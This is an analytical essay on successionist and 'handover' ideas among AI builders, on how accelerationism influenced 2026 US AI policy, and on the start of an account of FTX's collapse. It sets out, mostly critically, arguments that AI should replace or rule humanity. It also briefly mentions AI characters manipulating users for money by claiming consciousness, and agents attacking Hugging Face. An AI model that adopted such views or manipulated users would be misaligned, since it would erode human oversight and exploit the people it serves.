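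A few premises come up across the camps, mainly that AI will transform the world and that the technology will keep advancing whatever any one company does. Amodei and Suleyman dispute part of this by writing that institutions must steer technology, but both still run organisations that build it. Leaders who take the advance for granted may argue hard about speed, safety tests and regulation without discussing whether to build superintelligence at all. Kennedy's advisers similarly skipped a more basic question during the missile crisis.

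A single company's leaders may still share a doctrine, even if the industry doesn't. Outsiders can't tell from essays and interviews, because they would need to know which proposals the leaders had refused to consider. Yudkowsky, who opposes building superintelligence at all, is outside the companies trying to build it.

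## How far have ideas of AI replacing or ruling humanity spread among its builders?

*Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), published by the news site Axios on 25 November 2026, reported that people inside Anthropic commonly think humanity should surrender some decisions to superintelligent AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the report the same day. Much of the argument came from people using the same words to mean different things.

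Successionists would welcome, or at least accept, AI replacing humanity. In a handover, people survive but entrust the direction of society to AI. Someone who favours handover may want everyone alive today to have a long and comfortable life, but people would lose the final say over laws, wars and what the economy is for. Delegation is more modest, since people give an AI system a job, such as driving a car, and can take the job back.

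| | Do people survive? | Who decides where society goes? | Can people change their minds later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation | Yes | People | Yes, one job at a time |
| Handover | Yes | AI | Only if the AI lets them |
| Successionism | Not necessarily | AI | No |

People can delegate so much to AI that they hand over control without anyone choosing to. If AI systems ran the power grid, the banks and the army for long enough, people might keep the legal right to take those jobs back but no longer know how to do them.

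### What supporters of replacement have said

The idea of AI replacing humanity is decades old. The roboticist Hans Moravec published *Mind Children* in 1988, and he described future machines as our progeny, "ourselves in more potent form" (quoted in Jan Kulveit, *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, 2025). Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta who helped develop reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), gave a talk called "AI Succession" in 2023. He also compares AI to children, whom parents guide and eventually stop controlling.

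The best-known private exchange on this subject is one Elon Musk described to the broadcaster Tucker Carlson in 2023. Musk said that Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, had once called him a "speciesist" for putting people ahead of digital minds. This is Musk's account of an argument with a business rival, so it is weak evidence of what Page believes.

In June 2025 Daniel Faggella, an entrepreneur who writes about AI, held a symposium in San Francisco on the "worthy successor". This is his term for an AI so capable and wise that people would prefer it to decide the future of life.

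Musk now uses similar language. In *Handing over humanity*, the writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026) quotes him calling the spread of superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then gives way to the operating system. Teslo thinks Musk has made peace with the possibility of replacement. Musk may mean something milder, since he has also backed technology that would link human brains to computers so that people can keep up with AI.

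In 2017, Sam Altman used the bootloader metaphor to describe a fate to avoid. He wrote that people could either be the bootloader for digital intelligence and then fade out, or find a way to merge with it. In May 2026, he wrote that OpenAI wanted to build tools to elevate people, "not entities to replace them", according to The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*.

### The case for replacement, and who would have to agree

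The strongest argument for successionism starts from a premise that many of its opponents share, that a mind's moral worth doesn't depend on whether it runs on neurons or chips. If AI minds could have much better lives than ours, with no illness and little suffering, a world full of them might contain more good than a world full of people. The philosopher Derek Shiller argued in the journal *Bioethics* in 2017 that artificial creatures with better lives would be a better use of the planet's limited resources.

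Sutton's comparison of AI to children gives another reason. Each generation replaces one that held different beliefs, and hardly anyone thinks the people of 1700 should have prevented us from existing because we would disagree with them.

A common but much weaker argument is that replacement is inevitable. Predicting replacement is not a reason to welcome it, and people who think they can't prevent it may stop trying, which makes it more likely. Kulveit also points out that genocidal movements have nearly always claimed to know where history was going.

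One objection is that nobody can yet tell whether an AI system has experiences. If the successors had none, replacing humanity would leave no one to enjoy the improvement. Another is that the moral worth of AI minds is a reason to treat them well, but isn't enough to justify removing people. Shiller tries to justify removing them by arguing that resources are limited, but the same argument would let a happy human nation displace an unhappy one, which almost nobody accepts.

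Supporters also tend to defend the mild claim that some future humanity, much wiser than we are, would choose to give way to AI, but rely on the stronger claim that the kind of succession likely to happen soon would be good. The first claim may be true, but the second doesn't follow from it.

The hardest problem for plans to replace humanity is consent. Most people want their own children to inherit the world, so Kulveit thinks the main routes to replacement are force and trickery. Even if 99% of the world's 8 billion people agreed to be replaced, 80 million would be removed against their will. A slower version, in which people had fewer and fewer children until there were none, might avoid violence, but everyone who wanted children would have to go without.

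As a successionist can point out, nobody voted for the industrial revolution either. But people could still argue about factories, regulate them and close some of them, and nobody could do the same after human extinction.

### Why builders might want to believe it

Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, wanted to know why such ideas spread, whether or not they are true. He treats them as memes, meaning ideas considered as things that pass from person to person. His account has four steps:

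1. Most people who make AI more capable know the basic argument for danger. It is hard to see why humanity would stay in control of minds far more powerful than its own.
2. They do the work anyway. Almost everyone wants to be the hero of their own story, so they feel a tension between what they are doing and how they see themselves.
3. People constantly recombine old ideas and repeat the results. Most combinations go nowhere, but people are quick to adopt and pass on one that relieves a tension they share.
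4. The ideas that spread are therefore those that let a builder think that he is a hero, that he is on the right side of history, and that the future will be good. Successionism does all of this by turning the disaster he fears into his achievement.

Builders have other reasons for discomfort, including grief at the prospect of becoming obsolete and a lifetime of seeing progress usually make life better. They can also combine many old ideas, such as contempt for human cruelty, opposition to racism (which people can extend to "speciesism") and the physics of effective accelerationism, a movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible.

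Not all of Kulveit's examples fit. He quotes Marc Andreessen's manifesto for its celebration of conquest, but in the same passage Andreessen insists that people will always be the masters of technology, which is the opposite of successionism.

Successionism is only one way to relieve the tension, and Kulveit calls it a less common one. A builder can tell himself that careful people should develop AGI before careless people do, that he has to be close to the work to make it safe, or that the danger is small. The directors of Corvane, the invented company, chose the first belief. They do not want humanity replaced, but their belief still speeds up their work.

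Researchers could test Kulveit's claim that the pressure to adopt such ideas grows as AGI approaches and is stronger in people with closer social ties to its developers. Suppose a survey found that 2% of engineers at ordinary software companies thought it acceptable for AI to replace humanity, compared with 8% of Corvane's new recruits and 14% of the same recruits two years later. Six points of the 12-point gap would have existed when the recruits joined, and the other six would have developed on the job.

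The later rise would fit Kulveit's theory, but it could also come from group polarization or from hearing better arguments. To distinguish these explanations, the survey would have to measure how uneasy people felt about their work. If the uneasiest recruits had changed their minds most, that would be good evidence that the tension was responsible.

The public record so far is slight evidence against his view. Moravec wrote decades before anyone was close to AGI, and Sutton and Shiller made their careers mostly in research rather than at frontier developers. Ginevra Lily Davis, whose essay "The Silicon Man" Teslo considers the best account of the wish for replacement, is a writer. Page and Musk are exceptions because both have had great power over AI companies. Ordinary employees have good reason not to say publicly that they would accept human extinction, so published statements probably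 miss some who would.

### A theory that could explain away anything

Readers of Kulveit's essay objected that he could dismiss almost any belief this way. People who fear AI can also see themselves as heroes, and the economist Tyler Cowen has suggested that the fear appeals to people partly because they feel they know a momentous secret. One reader complained that most people who study how ideas spread are looking for a scientific reason why their opponents are wrong.

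Kulveit replied that many ideas spread because they are useful, such as the rule that drivers should stop at red lights, which prevents crashes. He argued that the spread of successionism needs another explanation because it doesn't help anyone predict events, make things or cooperate. He doubted that good arguments explain it, since hardly any philosophers accept successionism and those who examine it find clear mistakes. He agreed that the fear of AI is also a strange case.

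Kulveit's answer is only partly convincing. He set out to explain why successionism spread without judging whether it was true, but his answer depends on the arguments for it being bad. If Shiller's argument were sound, some people might believe it because they had followed the reasoning. The theory is more useful as advice to believers, and to critics of AI, to be suspicious of elegant answers that make them the hero.

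AI systems can spread these ideas too. Kulveit describes opposing pressures on them. On poorly moderated services, the most successful AI characters are those that persuade users to give them time and money, and claiming to be conscious helps them do this. Developers, by contrast, train their assistants to seem harmless and content. He expects the result to be mostly mild, with more talk of partnership between people and AI than open calls for replacement. He offers no measurements and says the overall effect is unclear.

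### The case for handover

Soon after moving to San Francisco in autumn 2026, Teslo met a man who was building AI at one of the big companies and expected an AI to rule humanity permanently. "It's not my preferred outcome," he told her, but he thought nobody could stop superintelligence now, and he was much more afraid that everyone would die. Unlike a successionist, he accepted AI rule only as the least bad future he thought possible.

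Scott Alexander, a widely read blogger, makes a more positive case for handover in his essay "Against Against Handover". He describes several versions, and Teslo thinks he favours one he calls "God". If people built a godlike AI and were satisfied that it was fully aligned, Alexander would rather let it choose its own direction and humanity's. If an AI really wanted what was good and understood it better than we do, overruling it would usually make things worse.

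Alexander's argument depends heavily on people having "satisfied themselves" that an AI is benevolent, and Teslo asks how anybody could establish that. Evan Hubinger's remark that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence suggests that this condition is far from met. Even if Alexander is right about his imaginary AI, that is not by itself a reason to trust a real one.

In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, the essayist Jack Despain Zhou (2026) says he thinks nobody could meet the condition. He argues that even one person has competing wishes, and humanity is far more divided. Zhou writes "I do not consent" and argues that an AI that ruled for everyone's good would have to side permanently with some people against others, and that the losers would be right to resist.

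Voters can dismiss a government, which weakens the reply Alexander's supporters could make that every government sides with some people against others. The columnist Ezra Klein, in *Изкуственият интелект може да ни направи по-богати от всякога*, a Bulgarian translation of his New York Times essay, asks Americans to imagine a button that would make China vastly more powerful than the United States and Americans richer than ever. They would get new medicines, cheap energy and a life without compulsory work, but could never regain their power. Klein thinks many AI builders are offering a more extreme version of this deal, with AI in China's place.

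Some people who fear what AI companies are doing still share their picture of success. When Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic to warn about AI, appeared on *The Daily Show*, the host Jon Stewart mocked the promised utopia. Coxon interrupted to say that he believed in it, and described a society with no jobs and high incomes for all. He was talking about work rather than who would govern, so this doesn't make him a supporter of handing power to AI.

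### Handover without believers

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, adapted OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus* from a lecture he gave at Harvard on 22 October 2026. The essay states his own views rather than the company's. He thinks many people in the industry expect that humans will no longer run the world but seldom say so, and he calls this shared expectation the "silent consensus".

Ball asks his audience to imagine a company whose AI systems do the research, negotiate the contracts and decide where to invest, all better than its human competitors. If the company's managers only slow it down, its owners will want them to stop interfering. As this spreads across the economy, competition forces everyone else to do the same, and markets may come to serve machines as much as people. Ordinary people might do very well, or they might lose their influence to machines or to a few very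 rich humans.

No one in this story has to believe in handover. Even if Corvane's directors detested the idea, they would be under pressure to copy a rival whose AI approved contracts in a minute while Corvane's managers took a day. This explanation is a serious alternative to Kulveit's theory because it predicts that builders will give up control even if they find no story that makes them feel better about it. roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, has made a similar point, that organisations which commit themselves to AI have done best and the others end up following them.

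Ball wants people to resist, and calls his attitude "human chauvinism". According to The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, he proposed limiting the kinds of AI that companies build, restricting some knowledge of AI to a trusted few, and perhaps nationalising the industry. The Salient's critic objected that OpenAI would presumably be among the trusted few, and that Ball said little about what people should do with the power they kept. If the critic described the plan accurately, Ball would prevent rule by machines partly by giving a very small group more control.

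### The argument of November 2026

Rival executives had been criticising the idea of a handover to AI for weeks before the Axios report. Altman said early in the month that a cure for cancer would be "a terrible sales pitch" if it meant losing all control over the future, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI*. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on 22 November that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Neither named Anthropic.

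People familiar with discussions inside Anthropic told Mills that some employees had reached a consensus that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand over authority to superintelligent systems. Mills also cited an old Anthropic slide, made public in a lawsuit, that described the company's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, traces the slide to a 2023 presentation about Anthropic's safety policy and doubts that it went through full corporate approval. The phrase is also odd, because it describes a ruler that is itself confined.

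Mills's other evidence was Amodei's own remarks over two years. In February 2026 Amodei said that people would want AI to take over decisions on which lives depend, and that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons. In 2024 he predicted that AI systems would lead research projects and give orders to human scientists. These are mostly examples of delegation, though some would be hard to reverse. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* comes closer to handover because he imagined an economy in which AI systems decide what to reward people for, and control over everyone's income would bring a great deal of other power. But he offered this as one possibility and added that the rewards could follow from human values. He has also said that people should stay in charge of many things even if they make worse decisions than AI would, which a supporter of handover would be unlikely to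 say.

Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), an Axios article available on Ya Libnan, describes a post in which he accused the original report of confusing global government by AI with the automation of particular jobs, such as driving or designing a cancer drug. He said that rivals repeated slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products. The Straits Times noted that he did not address his earlier remarks. Mowshowitz checked the denial against Amodei's public statements and found it consistent.

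Not everyone at Anthropic accepts handover, either. Jan Leike, a senior safety researcher who joined from OpenAI in 2024, publicly rejected Ball's "silent consensus". Boaz Barak of OpenAI also wants people to keep control. He would use monitoring and well-behaved AI systems to keep dangerous ones below the level where they could threaten the world. But he thinks this requires limiting the speed of progress, and he doesn't know a good way to do that.

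Both camps had commercial reasons for what they said. Anthropic had gone public less than a week earlier, and its shares fell below their first-day price on the day of the report. OpenAI and Meta compete with it, and some AI leaders told Mills privately that they feared talk of handover would feed a public backlash. The statements are therefore better evidence of what executives think the public wants to hear than of what the executives believe.

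Amodei says that legitimate democratic processes must govern AI. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* argues that a democratic process would begin by asking whether to build AGI at all, and that "No one voted for this". Amodei has suggested that representative governments might one day have input into Claude's constitution, the document that sets out the values Anthropic wants its AI to have, but he said he wouldn't do this yet because legislatures are too slow. The objection also applies to Altman and Wang, who champion human control but haven't put the question to a vote either.

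### How common are these views?

Nobody in the November dispute gave a figure for how many AI developers hold these ideas. Mills wrote of "some employees" and cited no survey. Teslo had been in San Francisco for three weeks when she wrote that support for handover was alarmingly common and that successionism didn't seem to be. Ball told Axios that expecting handover was "extraordinarily common" in AI safety circles, which extend well beyond the developers, and that people who expect it don't always think it is good.

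People can call a view common when only a small minority holds it. If 10% of a company's staff favoured handing over to AI and each employee discussed the future with 20 randomly chosen colleagues, about 88% of employees would have talked to at least one supporter (1 − 0.9²⁰). If only 2% favoured it, about a third would have. Journalists hear mainly from people willing to talk, who may be those most troubled by what their colleagues say.

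A useful survey would need separate questions on whether people expect handover, whether they want it, and whether they would accept it to avoid extinction. The man Teslo met would answer yes, no and yes. A single question about "giving AI control" would group him with Alexander, and perhaps with people who only want self-driving cars.

If Ball is right about competition, opinions matter less than how much of the work people still control. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, wants governments to require reports on how much of AI development the companies have automated. Anthropic has already reported, in its filing for the stock market listing, that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September 2026. Amodei says it wouldn't be safe for Claude to build new frontier models entirely on its own, but he hasn't said how much of the work people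 must keep.

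## How did accelerationism reach American AI policy?

Effective accelerationists (e/acc) welcome the competitive pressure to hand work to machines, which Dean Ball wants people to resist, and they want governments to stay out of its way. *Tech Strikes Back*, in The New Atlantis, traces their movement to Twitter posts in May 2022. Within three years, people who shared its hostility to AI regulation were working in the White House. It is much less clear how much the posts helped them get there.

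The best-known founder of effective accelerationism wrote as "Beff Jezos". In December 2023 Forbes compared voice recordings and identified him as Guillaume Verdon, a former quantum computing engineer at Google. Verdon had co-founded Extropic, which had raised about $14 million to develop a new kind of AI chip, according to Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024). He therefore stood to profit if AI grew quickly.

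### The argument from physics

Verdon sets out the reasoning in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, an early post under his pseudonym:

1. When energy flows through matter, the matter tends to rearrange itself to capture more of that energy and give it off as waste heat. Verdon infers that the universe favours futures in which more of this happens.
2. Life is good at capturing energy, and intelligence makes it better.
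3. Companies and states are like larger organisms that compete for resources. Capitalism moves resources to the useful ones, so it is itself a form of intelligence.
4. Regulators can't understand or steer anything so complex. When they make companies behave alike, they also remove the variety that natural selection needs.
5. People should therefore follow the "will of the universe" and speed the process up.

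He adds that e/acc has no particular loyalty to biological life, which brings him close to the successionists.

The first step relies on the physicist Jeremy England, who studies systems that an outside source of energy keeps pushing, such as a dish of chemicals in sunlight. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an essay that checks e/acc against England's paper, finds no mistake in his derivation but thinks it can't support Verdon's conclusion. England compares two states, A and B, in which such a system might end up. In simplified form, his result is

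ln(chance of A ÷ chance of B) = E + R + D + F

where each letter stands for a difference between A and B. E is positive if A is closer to thermal equilibrium with its surroundings, and R is positive if A can more easily turn back into the starting state. D is positive if the system gives off more energy as heat on its way to A. F is positive if that amount varies less from one route to another.

Verdon's argument uses only D. Suppose D is +3, E is −4, and the other two are zero. The total is −1, so A is only about 0.37 times as likely as B, even though the system gives off more energy on the way to A.

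D may also be close to zero. Sunlight ends up as heat whether it falls on a tree or on bare soil. Mercury has no life, yet it absorbs and emits roughly as much solar energy as the Earth. The theory also requires an outside source of energy, and the universe as a whole has no known one, so the theory can't show what the universe favours.

The fifth step would fail even with better physics, because a tendency in nature isn't a reason for people to promote it. Many infants used to die of natural causes, and that didn't give doctors a reason to let them die. One reader made the same point under Verdon's post by imagining a doctor who won't treat a woman's cancer because the universe wants the nutrients in her body back. Nobody would need to campaign for acceleration if it were as unavoidable as gravity, and if people can choose whether to accelerate, they need some other reason to choose it.

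The fourth step is the strongest, and it doesn't depend on thermodynamics. Officials know less about a new technology than the people who build and buy it, and a rule that suits today's products can block better ones. But Verdon supports this with the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness rises faster when fitness varies more. Fitness here means success at spreading, so a chatbot that lonely people can't stop paying for would count as very fit.

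### Land's machine and Andreessen's manifesto

Verdon credits the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence to Nick Land, a British philosopher whose writings in the 1990s inspired the first accelerationists. Land described capitalism as a process escaping human control, and he did not want to stop it. Some older accelerationists were unimpressed by their successors. Xenogothic's *Effective Accelerationism* (2023) calls e/acc "a centrist accelerationism" and reports that Garry Tan, a technology executive, defended it as nonpartisan and described himself as a moderate Democrat.

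Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, borrowed Land's phrase "techno-capital machine" but made it reassuring, writing that the machine "works for us". The phrase appears in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which his firm published on 16 October 2023. He argues that growth can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology, and that the first two are running out. Following the economist Friedrich Hayek, he argues that central planners can't replace markets because the knowledge they would need is spread among millions of buyers and sellers. Because AI could prevent deaths, he calls the deaths that result from slowing it "a form of murder".

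Andreessen's argument that slowing AI is a form of murder includes the deaths a delay would cause but leaves out the deaths it could prevent. Suppose a year's delay caused a million deaths that AI medicine would have prevented, but lowered the chance of an AI disaster that killed everyone by 0.1 percentage points. The delay would save 8 million lives on average. If it lowered the chance by only 0.01 points, it would save 800,000, and Andreessen would be right to oppose it. His conclusion therefore depends on the risk being very small. The manifesto doesn't estimate the risk, and it lists "existential risk" as one of the names for what it calls a campaign to demoralise society.

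### From posts to appointments

The first link, from Verdon to Andreessen, is documented. Andreessen's manifesto ends with a list of "patron saints" that includes both Land and Verdon's pseudonym, @BasedBeffJezos. Forbes' *Who Is BasedBeffJezos, The Leader Of The Tech Elite's 'E/Acc' Movement?* quotes Verdon saying that anyone who creates an ideology in the age of social media has "got to engineer it to be viral". By his own account, then, Verdon engineered e/acc to spread, though he designed it for people on Twitter and not for officials.

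Podcasts gave the ideas a wider audience among investors. The investor Joe Lonsdale interviewed Verdon on his podcast and presented e/acc as the "antidote" to gloomy stories about technology. Any effect the interview had on policy is inferred, since hosts tend to invite guests they already like.

Money is the next link between accelerationism and American AI policy. Andreessen moved his support to Donald Trump before the 2024 election, and Elon Musk spent more than $250 million to help Trump win, according to The Korea Times' *Silicon Valley faces Democratic reckoning after betting on Trump* (2026). The donations are documented, but the claim that accelerationist ideas motivated them is an inference. The entry on the manifesto in Kris Yotam's wiki gives another explanation for Andreessen's switch, citing a New York Times report that he changed sides because of Joe Biden's proposed minimum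 tax on billionaires.

Trump made David Sacks, a venture capitalist and co-host of the podcast *All-In*, his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. He named Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at Andreessen Horowitz, senior policy adviser on AI. When Sacks left his post in March 2026, he became co-chair of the president's science council. *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) lists Marc Andreessen, Mark Zuckerberg and Sacks's co-host David Friedberg among the council's members.

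The claim that e/acc supplied these officials' reasons is still an inference. Sacks has argued mainly that America must stay ahead of China. *The Trump Administration’s AI Policy Framework Has an Ideology* (Smith, 2026) also quotes him comparing stopping technology to "ordering the tides to stop". That resembles Verdon's appeal to the will of the universe and has the same weakness, because if technology were unstoppable, nobody would need to lobby against rules meant to stop it. But many people who have never heard of Verdon think technology is unstoppable, so the resemblance doesn't show that Sacks got the idea from e/acc.

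### The White House argument of 2026

In March 2026 the administration asked Congress to override state AI laws and keep regulation light. That spring Anthropic began releasing Mythos, a model that officials realised could help people carry out serious cyberattacks. A White House team had been negotiating an order to increase oversight, and the plan came to include a 90-day government review of new frontier models.

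Much of the account below comes from *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by the Hindustan Times. It relies largely on unnamed people, some of whom had probably lost the argument. In May Sacks persuaded Trump to scrap the order. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, told others it was a last-minute call. She and Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, had not expected it and were unhappy. Bessent feared that AI-led attacks could badly damage banks. He and Wiles urged Trump to act anyway, and on 2 June Trump signed a slimmer order.

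Ten days later, in a much more drastic move, the office of Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' citizenship, so it blocked everyone. The company said it had about 90 minutes' warning and was given no specific reasons, according to Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026). Sacks defended the administration the next day and said the ball was "in Anthropic's court".

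In the months after the May dispute, Wiles, Bessent and other officials met almost daily to discuss safeguards. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July added to officials' fears. Demis Hassabis of Google proposed an industry-funded body that would set standards for AI developers, much as a similar body does for American stockbrokers. Many executives liked the idea, but Zuckerberg, Musk and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, each told Trump they disliked it, partly because they feared it would concentrate power in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Trump did not set up the body.

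In mid-September, after Dario Amodei and others had called for a coordinated slowdown, Trump said the only AI regulation America needed was a "strong and smart president". Hours later he phoned Huang, who was on stage at an *All-In* event, and told the audience that AI would not take over the world. Vice-President JD Vance said that companies begging for regulation felt to him like "a bit of a Trojan horse".

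On 29 September Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The same day six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vance praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies instead of regulating them.

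Trump also created an AI task force. Chamath Palihapitiya, another *All-In* host, was one of the people mentioned as a possible leader. But Trump chose the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026).

### The midterms and the accord

Sacks had endorsed a campaign operation of more than $100 million to elect supporters of Trump's AI policy in the November midterms. On 3 November the Democrats won both houses of Congress. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote.

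Both main AI funding networks claimed success. The figures below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, which counted the results before two of Leading the Future's races were decided.

| Network | Backed by | Wants | Spent | Candidates elected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen and other technology investors and executives | Light federal rules | At least $54 million | 41 of 48 |
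| Public First | Amodei and other AI safety advocates | Stricter rules | More than $63 million | 10 of 17 |

Leading the Future won 85% of its races and Public First 59%, but Leading the Future had backed plenty of candidates in safe seats, many with little record on AI. Close races are more informative. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that the side favoured by AI and cryptocurrency money had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the following morning. White counts the two industries together, and the cryptocurrency industry spent far more than either AI network, so her figure is weak evidence about the effect of AI money alone.

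The Straits Times' *US midterms* notes that the president's party usually loses seats in midterms, and that voters were angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran. The election result therefore doesn't show what voters thought of accelerationism.

Trump can still veto any bill the new Congress passes after it meets in January. But before the election, two senior Republicans, John Thune and Ted Cruz, were negotiating with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar over a bill that would let the government block unsafe models.

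On 3 December the accord's signatories agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal safety team by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and will "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then. The accord has no legal force, so the main consequence of missing a date is embarrassment.

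### Was it capture?

If accelerationist doctrine had captured American policy, we would expect the government to follow it even when other motives favored a different decision. Three other explanations could also account for many of the decisions that fit the doctrine.

| Decision | Accelerationist doctrine | Financial interest | Rivalry with China | Ordinary deregulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping the 90-day review | Fits | Fits | Fits partly | Fits |
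| Cutting off foreigners' access to two models | Fits badly | Unclear | Fits | Fits badly |
| Rejecting the industry-funded regulator | Fits | Fits | Unclear | Fits partly |
| Buying only AI that meets a federal standard of "objectivity" | Fits badly | Fits badly | Fits badly | Fits badly |

There is good evidence for financial interest as an explanation. Sacks's venture firm had to sell some of its AI holdings when he entered government but kept others, including a stake in Musk's SpaceX, which owns xAI. Some administration officials privately looked into whether he could profit from blocking regulation. The executives who opposed the industry regulator feared their rivals would run it, so their objections also matched their companies' interests. But someone who believes in AI will also invest in it, so Sacks's holdings can't show whether his belief or his investments came first.

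Rivalry with China explains the June directive better than anything else here, because the order was aimed at foreigners. It explains the May decision less well, because people who want to beat China can still disagree about whether to test a model first. Sacks argued that a 90-day review would let China catch up, while Bessent's worry about attacks on banks was also a national security argument.

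Ordinary support for deregulation explains much of the rest. Republican politicians opposed business regulation long before 2022, and Cruz has warned against letting even "the supposedly benign kind" of regulation slow AI. The last row of the table, an order against "woke AI", fits none of the four and seems to come from the Republican quarrel with liberal institutions. Verdon and Andreessen both object to governments controlling what people build or say, so neither ought to like the order.

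The evidence of capture is mixed. Trump's aides had little luck convincing him that AI has serious downsides, which looks like the first mark of capture, a belief that evidence can't change. But the government as a whole did respond, if weakly, to Mythos and to the attack on Hugging Face. The second mark, punishment of dissent, is mostly missing. Wiles and Bessent disagreed openly enough for others to notice, but they kept their jobs and won a partial reversal.

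The May decision is troubling because one call could apparently undo months of work by a team that had consulted a range of companies. Sacks didn't need to convert the government to a doctrine, only to reach one man at the right moment. If Bessent had made the last call, the order might have survived, but policy would have been just as vulnerable to the next caller.

### The accelerationists' reply

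Accelerationists think their opponents are the ones who are ideologically captured. Andreessen's manifesto describes opponents of technology as "captured by these zombie ideas", many of which he traces to Communism. In September the *All-In* hosts spent much of an episode portraying the alarm over Jacob Coxon's warnings as an organised "doomer" campaign. Sacks has long warned that the leading AI companies want regulation because it would keep out competitors.

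Parts of this case are strong. People worried about AI have an organised movement with wealthy backers, and Amodei, whose company sells AI, helped fund Public First. Strict licensing could suit large developers that can afford lawyers and auditors. Some of the movement's members also know one another well, live near one another and read the same websites, so they meet the same conditions for group polarization as the investors around *All-In*.

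Sacks also predicts that if the federal government had the power to approve models, Democrats would use it to censor the models' output. Governments are tempted to do this, and the order against "woke AI" from the administration he served is an example. His worry is a good reason to limit any regulator's powers to safety, whichever party is in power.

The claim that fear of AI is an ideology already in power is weaker. By December 2026, people who feared AI had obtained no binding federal limit on how fast companies develop it. Two-thirds of voters in the NBC exit poll said AI would do more harm than good, and a campaign of a few hundred people around San Francisco is unlikely to have made that opinion so common. Voters had seen data centres and AI-enabled hacking for themselves, though they could still be wrong.

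Sacks made a fairer challenge in September, when he asked why companies that want to slow down need the government's permission (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*). They don't need it, and OpenAI paused some of its training that summer without asking. But a company that slows down alone may lose its place to a rival, which is why Amodei wants a coordinated slowdown. Vance's suspicion of a Trojan horse can be tested against the text of any resulting bill, since a law that exempts small developers or charges them less would be a poor way for Anthropic and OpenAI to keep them out.

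## What does the collapse of FTX show about an insular circle with a moral mission?

FTX was an exchange where customers deposited money and traded cryptocurrency. Sam Bankman-Fried co-founded it in 2019, and investors valued it at $32 billion at its peak. He and several of his closest colleagues were effective altruists who said they wanted to get rich to give the money away. FTX collapsed in November 2022, leaving customers, investors and lenders short by more than $11 billion, according to the Associated Press's *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction* (2026). A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy a year after the collapse.

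Prosecutors and bankruptcy lawyers read the group's private messages and questioned its members under oath. Outsiders rarely learn so much about how a small circle reached its decisions.

### A circle of friends

Bankman-Fried also controlled Alameda Research, a trading firm he had started in 2017. FTX told the public that the two companies were separate, but he directed both, with help from a few friends.

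| Person | Position | Tie to Bankman-Fried | Prison sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Bankman-Fried | Founder of Alameda, co-founder and head of FTX | | 25 years |
| Caroline Ellison | Head of Alameda | Former colleague, on-and-off girlfriend | 2 years |
| Gary Wang | Co-founder and technology chief of FTX | Friend from maths camp and university | None beyond time served |
| Nishad Singh | Head of engineering at FTX | Friend of his younger brother | None beyond time served |
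| Ryan Salame | Head of FTX's Bahamian company | Colleague he valued for loyalty, by Ellison's account | 7½ years |

Ellison, Wang and Singh pleaded guilty to fraud and testified against Bankman-Fried. Salame pleaded guilty to breaking campaign finance law and helping to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. Bankman-Fried shared a penthouse in the Bahamas with several colleagues, so any of them who quarrelled with him at work still had to live with him.

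John Ray, who had overseen Enron's bankruptcy, took over FTX on the day it filed for bankruptcy. He wrote in a sworn declaration to the court that he had never seen "such a complete failure of corporate controls", as Chapman (2022) reported in *FTX's new CEO worked on Enron's bankruptcy*. Staff asked for payments in an online chat, and supervisors approved them with emojis.

Ray's team published a longer report on controls in April 2023. They found that a handful of employees had "virtually limitless power" to move money and to hire and fire, according to Kitco's *FTX's first interim report since bankruptcy reveals massive failures* (2023). In passages quoted by the South China Morning Post, they also wrote that the leaders "stifled dissent" and joked about losing track of millions of dollars. FTX didn't have a full list of its employees.

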